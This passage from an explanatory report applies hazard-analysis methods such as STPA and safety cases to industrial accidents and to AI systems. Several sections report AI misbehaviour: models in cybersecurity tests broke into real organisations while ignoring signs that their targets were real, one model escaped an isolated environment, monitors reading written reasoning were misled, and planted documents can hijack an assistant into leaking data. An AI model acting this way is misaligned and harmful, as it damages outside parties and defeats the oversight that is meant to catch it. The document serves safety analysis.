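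When people disagree about what counts as a loss, analysts do better to combine all their loss sets and search for hazards to the combined set. They can do this without settling the disagreement first. A hazard list that is complete for the combined set is also complete for every smaller set inside it, because each state in the smaller set is also in the combined one. With the two sets of weights above, a country would be in a loss state if either version of x fell below 0.5.

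The combined list can be hard for designers to act on. If someone regards every government decision made without a human as a loss, the list has to include hazards such as a tax office switching on software that approves refunds. Other people want this software, so preventing the hazard would deprive them of something they value. Someone still has to decide which losses are worth preventing, but they can see the hazards when they decide.

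The combined set also contains only losses that somebody has proposed. The makers of the anti-theft device that stranded the Washington State ferries could have combined the views of every car owner they knew and still missed the problem, because they would also have needed to ask someone who ran a ferry.

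## Can the system model be trusted when a component has learned its behaviour?

A hazard list that is complete relative to a system model protects a real system only if the system behaves as the model allows. Engineers can usually check this for a relay or a valve, which comes with a specification and does much the same thing every day. This is harder to check for a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. Examples include a language model that issues refunds and a neural network that steers a car.

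The safest way to model a component that has learned its behaviour is to assume that it may give any command its interface accepts. This works well when the interface accepts only a few commands, but if the component can type anything into a computer, most of the difficulty is in getting the barriers around that computer right.

### What the model has to get right

Suppose an analyst has proved that a hazard list is complete relative to a model M. The proof covers every run of M, so it also covers the real system if everything the real system does matches some run of M. That requires four things:

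- Nothing crosses the system's boundary except what the model includes.
- The model shows every command, and every other channel through which one part can influence another.
- The model includes everything that each part can do.
- Whenever the system changes, somebody notices and updates the model.

A tree that falls on Ladkin's railway line crosses the system boundary, and a fire can spread between two cables through a channel missing from the diagram. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some change in a system or its surroundings, so change deserves particular attention.

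As with added detail, a false assumption often leaves the hazard list intact but introduces errors into the list of causes and the decisions that people base on it.

### The catalyst at Moerdijk

Shell's belief at Moerdijk that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst was a false assumption about a material's behaviour. *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the accident report by the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid (Dutch Safety Board), traces the belief to a 1977 laboratory test. Shell heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used, in a reactor where liquid fully covered the catalyst pellets, and found no reaction. From then on, it treated ethylbenzene as inert around the catalyst under all conditions.

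The plant that exploded differed from the test in two ways, both of which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists among the critical factors in the accident. First, its reactors sprayed liquid over the pellets from above, which left only a thin film on them. Poorly wetted pellets could form hot spots. Second, the catalyst came from another manufacturer, which had changed its production process in 2011. The share of hexavalent chromium, a strongly oxidising form, rose from at most 0.2% to as much as 5%.

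The new composition was within the specification Shell had agreed with the manufacturer, so the manufacturer didn't point out the change. The safety data sheet showed it, but Shell overlooked it. In a 2014 risk screening, the new pellets were assumed to have the same properties as the old ones. On the day of the explosion, the operator warmed the first reactor to 130°C, the same temperature as in the test.

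Several safety studies missed the reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst, and nobody asked whether the two could react. A design review in 1997 covered production and the chemical preparation of the catalyst, but skipped the warm-up because Shell considered it harmless. The plant's safety report from 2000 contained ten accident scenarios, none of which was an exploding reactor vessel. In 2010 and 2011 a further study looked specifically for dangerous reactions. Its method was intended for environmental effects and couldn't handle a substance as complex as the catalyst, so the team filled the gap with assumptions.

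According to KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, Shell's principal technical safety engineer said in a talk that the company's experiments on runaway reactions had left this reaction out because people assumed the liquid was inert.

Experience didn't correct the belief either. In 2010, a reactor at a similar plant in Nanhai, China, ran out of control during warm-up and reached 685°C. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and didn't look into the operators' explanation.

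"Pressure above the limit" would always have been a correct hazard for the Moerdijk reactor. But the designers assumed a runaway reaction was impossible during normal production, so they didn't install pressure relief that could limit one.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* warns against hindsight, which makes it easy to say that someone should have repeated the 1977 test. A chemical plant relies on so many beliefs that nobody could retest all of them every year, but changes help narrow down which ones to retest. Shell's own rules required a risk assessment for changes to the plant and its procedures, and a new catalyst was an obvious reason to question a result about the old one. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a basic test would have revealed the reaction.

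### A test environment with a way out

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered a false assumption about a boundary. AI developers test what a new model could do in a cyberattack by asking it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They usually run these tests on machines with no internet connection, so that a break-in can't harm anyone.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity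 incidents*.

The false assumption was that nothing inside the exercise could reach a computer outside it. Suppose the loss is harm to people who never agreed to take part. In a model of the exercise with no connection to the outside, no run leads to that loss, so even an empty hazard list is complete. More careful analysis of events inside the environment would not have added an entry. Someone could have found the mistake by checking from inside whether the machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic lists careful validation of every access path among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

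Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later found that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had taken reckless actions to complete their task, though it still believed that the incidents would not have happened in an isolated environment. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that exercise.

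Two other incidents from 2026 help to distinguish knowing where a system's boundary is from predicting how a model will behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave a model internet access. They knew where the boundary was, but the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, by contrast, started in an isolated environment and broke out through a software flaw that nobody knew about.

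A boundary that holds against ordinary software may therefore fail against a capable model. An engineer can check a gas tank's wall without considering whether the gas could work out a way through it. With an AI agent, whether the boundary holds depends partly on what the agent can do, so the analyst can't check the boundary separately from the agent's capabilities.

### What nobody has written down

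An analyst can read an ordinary controller's requirements and code. A refund program, for example, might contain the rule "pay if the item came back within 30 days". A language model that does the same job has training data, instructions and test results, but none of these determines how it will respond to a new message. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It finds that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks.

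Tests can partly replace the missing specification. If a component fails with probability p on each test, the chance that it passes n independent tests is:

(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.05. So if a component passes 3,000 tests in a row, engineers can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, but only if the tests resemble the cases it handles in use.

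Anthropic's figures show how much that condition matters. In its first review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. It later built a simulated exercise that recreated elements of the incidents and had no solution inside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that combined no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. A low average rate can therefore hide a situation in which a model usually misbehaves.

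A controller's process model, its information about the process it controls, is harder to locate when the controller is a language model. Engineers could find the Mars Polar Lander's false record of a landing in its program, but the nearest equivalent for a language model is often what it writes about its situation.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed their targets were part of a simulation. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. In the reruns, stronger signs that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the original evidence, without the rest of the exercise,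 were much more likely to recognise a real system.

This also matters for monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated.

Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people could interpret. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*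 (Smith et al., 2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

The need is growing because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

An explanation of a network's internal activity can also be convincing but wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time found brain activity related to the emotions in the pictures. Several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which haven't learned anything. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit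 alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says more broadly that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that people don't yet understand their limits well.

Even a good description of a learned component may not stay accurate. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of the simulated runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, so a description of one version can be badly wrong about the next. A company that buys access to a model could be in Shell's position with the catalyst if the supplier changes the model but stays within the agreed specification.

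The same version can also behave differently when its instructions or surroundings change. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Other agents are part of a model's surroundings too. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers who analyse parts separately assume, among other things, that a part acts the same on its own as within the whole. An agent that reads other agents' messages may easily violate this assumption, since the messages work as further instructions.

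### Assuming that it may do anything

An analyst can avoid most of these questions by not trying to predict the component. Let C be the set of all outputs that its interface accepts. In the system model, replace the component with one that may choose any member of C at any moment, whatever its inputs, and call the result M*. Then:

If a hazard list is complete relative to M* and a set of losses, it is complete for every version of the component with the same interface.

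The proof is a simple refinement argument. Each trained version chooses its outputs from C, so its runs are a subset of the runs of M*, and the list still covers them. Retraining, a strange prompt or a persuasive colleague can change which member of C the component chooses, but can't add a member to C. *RL-STPA* describes STPA as a worst-case method, and M* applies worst-case reasoning to the component as well as its environment.

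Consider an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It can approve a refund of the purchase price, refuse it, or pass the request to a person. Suppose five yes-or-no facts matter: whether the item has come back, whether the customer bought it in the last 30 days, whether it cost more than $100, whether the shop has already refunded it, and whether the account is under investigation for fraud. These define 32 contexts. With STPA's four types of unsafe control action, the analyst has to consider:

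3 commands × 4 types × 32 contexts = 384 cells

A team can work through 384 cells by hand. In one of them, the agent approves a refund that the shop has already paid. The team doesn't need to know whether the agent misread the record, acted on a lie or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's email, since the cell covers all three causes.

A complete hazard list doesn't make the shop safe. In some runs of M*, the agent approves every request it receives, so something other than the agent has to limit the damage. An ordinary program can stand between the agent and the bank, block second refunds and set a daily limit. If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day for items that cost up to $200, it could pay out $200,000 a day. With a daily limit of $5,000, it can't exceed that amount however it behaves. Engineers can test or even prove the program's properties because it contains no learned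 parts.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes a similar approach for software with machine-learning parts. Engineers assign at least one controller, such as an automated safeguard or a human supervisor, to each safety constraint they decide to address. They then ask why that controller might act unsafely, add or change controllers where necessary, and repeat STPA on the new control structure. This keeps the analysis up to date with their own changes, but retraining doesn't alter the control structure, so it wouldn't prompt them to repeat the analysis. If they have assumed that the learned component may do anything, they don't need to repeat it after retraining as long as the component's interface stays the same.

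The interface must be as narrow as the analyst thinks. If the agent also writes its own replies to customers, it can promise refunds the shop doesn't owe or tell someone that a recalled heater is safe. The model would then omit a command with an enormous number of possible values. The shop could avoid this by letting the agent choose only from a few fixed messages.

The proof does not cover secrecy, for the same reason that ordinary refinement can leak secrets. If an agent might refuse anyone, a refusal reveals nothing about the customer, but if it refuses only customers with a certain illness, a refusal reveals that the customer has it, even though the agent uses only the three permitted commands.

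A checking program strict enough to prevent every wrong refund would have to decide each case correctly by itself, and the shop would no longer need the agent. Assuming the worst is therefore most useful where people can accept limited harm, such as $5,000 of mistaken refunds.

### From three commands to any command

Now suppose the agent can type commands into a computer, as many agents that write software do. An ordinary keyboard produces 95 different characters, counting the space, so the number of possible strings of exactly 20 characters is:

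95^20 ≈ 4 × 10^39

A program that checked a billion 20-character strings every second would need about 10^23 years to check them all. Most of these strings are meaningless, but many useful commands are much longer than 20 characters. A command's effect also depends on its context. A command to run the file called "backup" does whatever that file contains, and the agent may have written the file a minute earlier.

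The analyst can shorten the list again by grouping commands by effect. For example, a command might read data, change data, send data off the machine, or do none of these. These four groups, with the same four types and 32 contexts, give 4 × 4 × 32 = 512 cells. Every string belongs in at least one group, because the last group includes everything the others leave out.

The list is finite again, but somebody now has to determine which group a command belongs to. This is easy for very simple commands. However, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell from the text of every possible program what that program will do. A filter for dangerous commands will therefore either let some through or block some harmless ones. It can also miss a program that the agent assembles through hundreds of small edits that each look harmless.

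The last group is a residual category, so it can include harmful commands that the other groups don't cover. For example, a command that keeps the processor running at full power for a month reads, changes and sends nothing of interest, but it could leave the shop with a large electricity bill.

It is usually better to control an effect at a point that every command has to pass through. If a machine has no connection to the outside, no string can send data off it, so the analyst doesn't have to understand the strings. Likewise, if the hardware makes a disk read-only, no string can change the data on it. For these effects, the analyst can ask about cables and permissions instead of language, and engineers are much better at answering those questions.

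They can still get the answer wrong, as Anthropic and Irregular did. An isolated machine is also of limited use to an agent that has to book flights or repair a live website. Once the agent needs a connection, the analyst has to say which of its possible actions over that connection are harmful, which is the grouping problem again.

### When the component steers a car

The worst-case assumption may not be useful even when the interface is small. In end-to-end driving, a neural network turns camera images and other sensor data more or less directly into driving decisions. *UniSTPA* (2025), a framework for analysing the safety of such systems, cites two documents on road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization: the standard ISO 26262 (2018), on functional safety, and the specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence.

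The network's basic outputs are steering, acceleration and braking, so the analyst can easily list what it might do. In the worst case, it steers into oncoming traffic at any moment. A checking program could forbid very sharp turns at high speed, but a gentler turn can also cause a collision. A car drifting sideways at 1 metre per second reaches a lane 3.5 metres away in 3.5 seconds, much as it would in normal overtaking.

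To tell the two apart, the checking program needs the positions of the other vehicles. If it gets them from the same cameras through another neural network, the analyst has to assume that the second network may also give any output, including "the road is clear". A separate radar with simple software can help detect a large object straight ahead, but it won't show whether a cyclist is about to turn or a police officer is waving the car into the other lane.

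For situations like these, the analyst has to rule out some of the network's possible outputs, or the model will allow a crash at every moment. The evidence for ruling them out comes from test drives and simulations, so the list of causes is complete only if those tests included the kinds of situation the car will meet on the road.

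## What have top-down analyses of general-purpose AI covered so far?

A general-purpose AI system may write a wedding speech for one person and repair payroll software for another, whereas a self-driving car only drives. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose system will do, so it is hard to know where an analysis should start.

Some researchers have applied STPA to a single use of a general-purpose system. Others have adapted risk assessment methods from nuclear engineering, or sorted every large-scale harm from AI into a few types. The lists that are logically guaranteed to be complete are short and very general. At more detailed levels, the analyses depend on what their authors, outside experts or, in one case, a language model could think of.

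### Narrowing the system to one use

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. Two each had a single medical purpose, one warning doctors of sepsis in premature babies and the other adjusting insulin doses. The third was a text-to-image system. To learn how people build and use such systems, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

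People can use a text-to-image system for almost anything, and Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control. They therefore picked one use, artists making storyboards for videos, and drew separate boundaries around collecting the data, building the model, and making and publishing a particular storyboard. Inside the last boundary, people can use prompts, image filters and the decision to publish to control what gets out.

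This made the analysis manageable but limited it to storyboards, leaving out the system's other uses, such as faking a photograph of a politician taking a bribe. The six losses are creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Rismani and colleagues link one hazard, the spread of false or harmful content, to the loss of quality and reputation. The list doesn't include harm to the people a fake picture deceives, so an analyst who cared about the politician would have to start again with a longer list of losses.

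Rismani and colleagues say their list of loss scenario types is not exhaustive. They add one type they consider unique to AI, in which retraining or new uses change what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards.

The number of scenarios in an STPA doesn't show how much the analysis covers. Crombie (2025) reports an analysis of a language-processing system with 13 control structures. The analysis produced 69 scenarios leading to unsafe control actions and 86 others, but 39 scenarios came from postulating three for each control structure. Postulating four for each would have produced 52 without any new knowledge of the system.

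In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that analysts can reuse for many AI systems. They considered how a loss of control could result from AI in each position of the control loop, from the controller to the process it controls and the sensors that report back. They tried the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

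Although the parts of a control loop form a closed list, the list of prompts for each part is not closed, and the prompts cover only a simple loop in everyday operation. Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully addressed groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or arrangements with no single controller. These gaps matter because people who fear a permanent loss of control often have these situations in mind.

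### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent working inside an AI company and finds that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar setting in which engineers use an agent to write code. It analyses a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so its findings don't describe any particular developer.

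The system boundary is the boundary of the company. The system includes three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent. The six losses are of intellectual property, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

Carlucci and colleagues leave death off their list of losses. They explain that loss of life, or of control over the planet, is a loss to society, which they treat as a separate and higher level. This keeps the analysis focused, but if the agent contributed to a fatal accident in a hospital, the analysis would include only the company's damaged reputation, legal trouble and lost revenue.

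They list eight hazards, including an agent having more permissions than its task requires and an agent working faster than the company can detect and stop a problem. They then check seven commands, such as stopping the agent or changing its permissions, for each of the four types of unsafe control action. Of the resulting 28 cells, 19 contain at least one entry. The cells for commands that stop too soon or last too long are all empty.

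At least two of the empty cells look like oversights. The safety team can replace a harmful output with one from a trusted model. The table lists failing to replace the output but omits replacing it too late, after somebody has used it, even though it lists stopping the agent too late. It also omits the case where the agent starts a process that keeps running long after its task is over, which belongs under commands that last too long. Neither omission is a gap in the logic, but the extra types are meant to stop analysts from overlooking such cases, and they failed to do so here.

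The list of commands has a larger omission. One of the eight hazards is that the company adopts the agent's code without an effective independent check, but none of the seven commands is to approve or merge code. Carlucci and colleagues chose a high level of abstraction and treated such mechanisms as parts of larger control loops. As a result, the table has no row for a reviewer who approves bad code, just as a table copied from the Moerdijk plant's design would have had no row for an emergency stop.

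They partly make up for this with another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. Using FRAM led them to focus on the reviewer. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who has just read it tends to check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can make this mistake. However, FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, so it doesn't suit an agent that is deliberately evading its controls.

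Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate candidate loss scenarios in each of Thomas's four classes. It produced about 250, which a second copy of the model grouped into about 30. The four classes logically cover every case, but the scenarios in each class depended largely on the model's suggestions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model this way can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe the analysis as "exploratory rather than exhaustive". They also expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards.

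*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, treating the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. One hazard is that somebody steers the analysis by tampering with the description of the system being analysed. The resulting hazard list could be complete relative to that description and still omit whatever the tamperer wanted to hide.

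### From capabilities to harms

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the properties of an AI system, which they call aspects, and work towards harms. They use four categories:

- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as planning.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows about, such as biochemistry.
- **Affordances:** what it has access to, such as the internet.
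- **Impact domains:** where the harm ends up, whether among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

A taxonomy divides these categories further, down to individual hazards on the fifth level. The assessor imagines one aspect at a time as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stays the same. For example, a model that is harmless with its present knowledge of computer security might be dangerous with much more. In deeper assessments, the assessor also considers pairs of aspects, since detailed knowledge of security matters more in a system that can reach the internet.

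The assessor then traces a path from the aspect to a harm. Suppose an AI office assistant answers questions using a store of company documents that anyone can add to. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. The assessor can follow this path forwards, as in an event tree. Working backwards from the leak to its causes, as in a fault tree, may reveal other routes to the same harm.

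As in a nuclear event tree, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of the steps along a path, for example:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors record only a broad band because nobody has the data for an exact figure. Carlucci and colleagues doubt that this kind of calculation can work for loss of control, because there is no established way to break such a catastrophe into steps, there are no past cases to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. Broad bands and written assumptions make a guess easier to criticise, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

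No step in this search is logically guaranteed to be exhaustive. It is hard to think of a path to harm that falls outside all four categories, but only because the categories are so broad. Wisakanto and colleagues write that listing all the ways AI could cause harm is impossible. They aim for comprehensive coverage on the upper three levels of the taxonomy and offer the lower two as illustrations that assessors must supplement. Even the upper levels are lists of individual capabilities and kinds of knowledge rather than divisions into A and not-A, so their completeness depends on the judgement of whoever wrote them. Assessors also decide when they have searched an aspect thoroughly enough, and record why.

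The headline result is the highest risk level of any scenario, so it may not change if the assessor misses some scenarios. Suppose an assessor finds 100 independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one occurs is about 10%, but the headline would be the same if the assessor had found only one of them. A separate table gives the number of scenarios found at each level, but readers still can't tell how many the assessor missed. The assessment tool is an early version that users have only begun to test.

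### A decision tree for large-scale harm

Unlike the other analyses, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) claims to give an exhaustive list. The outcome to be prevented is harm from AI technology on the scale of a whole society. The paper sorts every such harm into one of six types, using five yes-or-no questions about whoever created the technology. A "no" assigns the harm to a type, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

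| Question | Type if the answer is no | Safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Regulate algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs; monitor their combined effects |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Professional standards; systems that predict and limit their own impact |
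| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | Systems that learn what people want instead of maximising use |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | Audits, industry norms and laws |
| Were they acting mainly for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation (if yes, 6. State weaponisation) | A combination of technical and policy measures |

Critch and Russell compare the tree to a fault tree. Each question splits the remaining cases into A and not-A, so the six types are complete as long as each question has a definite answer. They also point out that completeness doesn't make a list useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is prime would also be exhaustive.

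The question about accountability contributes most to the list's completeness, because the later questions make sense only if somebody had expectations and intentions. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, although no single company had built the combination. Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge against gaps in the other types. It is therefore partly a residual category, but it is more useful than "other" because analysts who use it know to look at how systems from different makers affect each other.

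The types point to different safeguards, though more clearly for institutions than for engineers. In a story illustrating Type 3, governments use software to settle disputes, and it learns to make them dependent on it. In the story for Type 4, a company's software learns a similar tactic with its users, and the company carries on despite complaints from some employees because the tactic is profitable. An engineer might fix both programs in the same way, but the company in the second story also needs an outside auditor, because the people who could have ordered the fix didn't want it.

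The names of the types are narrower than the cases they cover. Type 4, "wilful indifference", contains every unintended harm whose creators expected a substantial risk. This includes harm caused by a company that took every precaution it could think of, though such a company would not be indifferent. An audit might find nothing to object to there, and the company would need better technical safeguards instead.

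Misuse is also hard to place, because the questions are about a technology's creators. If a terrorist uses a commercial model whose maker foresaw the danger, the harm belongs under Type 4, not "criminal weaponisation", because the terrorist didn't create the model. This classification is consistent, but someone looking for safeguards against terrorists would look under the wrong type. Another question about who used the technology, and why, would separate these cases.

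The tree is also of limited use for spotting danger in advance. Air traffic controllers can measure the distance between two aircraft, but a laboratory can't check whether its new product will have a bigger impact than it expects, because if it knew, it would change its expectations. The types therefore work better for choosing general safeguards than as hazards to monitor.

Later work has done more to collect risks than to show that a list of them is complete. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and review of published classifications, includes *TASRA* among its sources. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend the repository to assessors who need ideas for the lower levels of their taxonomy.

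### How do AI developers find hazards?

In 2025, Mylius found that some developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards. Workshops can identify important risks, but people can't tell from them whether the list is complete.

Working from outside, Carlucci and colleagues examined more recent frameworks and risk reports using a relative of STPA designed for early descriptions of a system. The method checks that every control loop has the parts it needs, including someone who gives each command and gets feedback on what happened. The team recorded about 50 points about completeness and consistency. For example, the public documents describe pausing or restricting a model, and assessing catastrophic risk, without naming who does either.

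They also found that the documents name someone who can temporarily allow a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody who can cut that use back. An outsider can find this kind of gap without knowing much about AI, by checking whether each power to expand something has a matching power to reduce it. But the check covers only what companies publish, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that someone inside the company may well have the power to cut use back.

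Developers themselves acknowledge some gaps. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic concedes in its April 2026 risk report that its models will discover communication channels that nobody monitors, and that it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model. OpenAI reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay before review. An agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue 360 in that time.

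### Comparing the lists with a later incident

The analyses define losses and system boundaries differently, so their numbers of hazards or scenarios aren't comparable.

| Analysis | Losses | System boundary | What it lists | Claim about coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues, text-to-image case | Six, from creativity to reputation | Data collection, model building and one storyboard | Hazards and scenarios from three control diagrams | Scenario types not exhaustive |
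| Carlucci and colleagues, STPA | Six, all to the company | One AI company | 8 hazards and about 250 scenarios in about 30 groups | Exploratory |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Harm to individuals, society or the biosphere | The AI system and the society around it | Hazards under four categories, on five levels | Comprehensive structure on the upper levels only |
| Critch and Russell | Harm on the scale of a society | Society as a whole | Six types | Exhaustive |

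Only *TASRA* uses logic to make its whole list exhaustive, and it does so by classifying the AI's creators rather than what goes wrong. The STPA studies take some exhaustive lists of categories from the method, such as the four types of unsafe control action, but rely on judgement to identify what belongs in each category.

A good test of a hazard list would resemble the fertiliser plant study, in which a team applied STPA without knowing about the fire that had already happened. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their hazards occur in practice. But a month after their paper appeared, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, so the hazards can be roughly checked against those incidents.

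The setting was different because the models were taking a test, not writing code for the company. One of the eight hazards still fits, since the models had internet access that their task did not require. The match is weak evidence that the list is good, because a hazard this broad would fit many incidents and a match is easy to find afterwards.

The losses fit less well, because the victims were outside organisations and harm to them would enter the analysis only as damage to the developer's reputation or legal position. The cause, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, would have been harder still to find. A control structure that stops at the developer's boundary has no arrow between the two companies, so nothing in it would have prompted an analyst to ask what each had told the other.

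## What can a relative completeness claim contribute to an AI safety case?

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case "missed the key dangers". In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) responds to failures like this with a method in which the people writing a safety case keep looking for reasons it might be wrong.

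A relative completeness claim partly answers the objection that a safety case's hazard list may leave something out. The claim works well for an AI system with a narrow interface, such as the online shop's refund agent. But nobody can fill in some of its most important entries for a general-purpose agent.

### The premise behind the list

Most safety cases contain a separate argument for each hazard. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The argument is that the makers have reduced each risk as far as reasonably practicable, so the pump is adequately safe for routine use. This conclusion follows only if the log omits no hazard that could make the pump unsafe for that use.

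With a hazard list H, a system model M and a set of losses L, the full argument is:

1. The system never enters a hazard on H.
2. In every run of M, a hazard on H comes before any loss in L.
3. Everything the real system does matches some run of M.

Therefore the real system never reaches a loss in L.

If the system reached a loss, the matching run of M would pass through a listed hazard, which the first premise rules out. Relative completeness is only the second premise. Evidence about valves, filters and staff training supports the first, and checks on the accuracy of M support the third. Calling the system "safe" also requires an argument that L contains every loss that matters.

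Engineers can rarely show that a hazard never occurs, so a more realistic version uses probabilities. If H is complete relative to M and L, then over any fixed period:

P(loss) ≤ P(a listed hazard occurs) + P(the system does something M doesn't allow)

If these two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.05, the upper limit on the risk is 0.051. Halving the probability of the listed hazards lowers the limit only to 0.0505, so the developer should spend the next month checking the model.

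*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for how to make safety cases for advanced AI. The developer breaks down the claim "the system won't cause a catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) leaving the company's servers. The rest of the case argues that none of the listed outcomes will happen, so it depends on the premise that the list is complete enough for this to rule out a catastrophe.

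They acknowledge that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, is unlikely to think of every strategy for causing a catastrophe, so they ask for one that is "sufficiently competitive" with the users and the AI systems at finding strategies. This standard is sensible against a few ordinary criminals, but it is much harder to meet when a small team has a few weeks to compete with everyone who will use the system after release, or with an AI that is better at finding strategies.

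In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this work for departing from established safety practice. They find it unclear which hazardous events a safety case for advanced AI should cover, and who should decide. For example, a model with a slightly wrong goal might count as a hazard in itself, or only once it could do billions of dollars of damage. Their own example of an argument that an AI system won't have a catastrophic impact covers two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to be aligned. A real case built this way would also need the premise that nothing else could cause a catastrophe.

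In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call it "fundamental" to have confidence that the analysts have identified all the hazardous scenarios. They attach a separate argument to the hazard list, explaining how the analysts generated, reviewed and updated it. In his argument for the pump's list, Hawkins argues that experienced people followed a rigorous, clearly defined process and reviewed the log thoroughly.

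These are useful reasons to trust the team, but the HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant also had experienced people and independent reviewers, and it still missed a cause of the later fire. Hawkins's pump log also omits allergic reactions to the materials, which reports from earlier pumps show patients can have.

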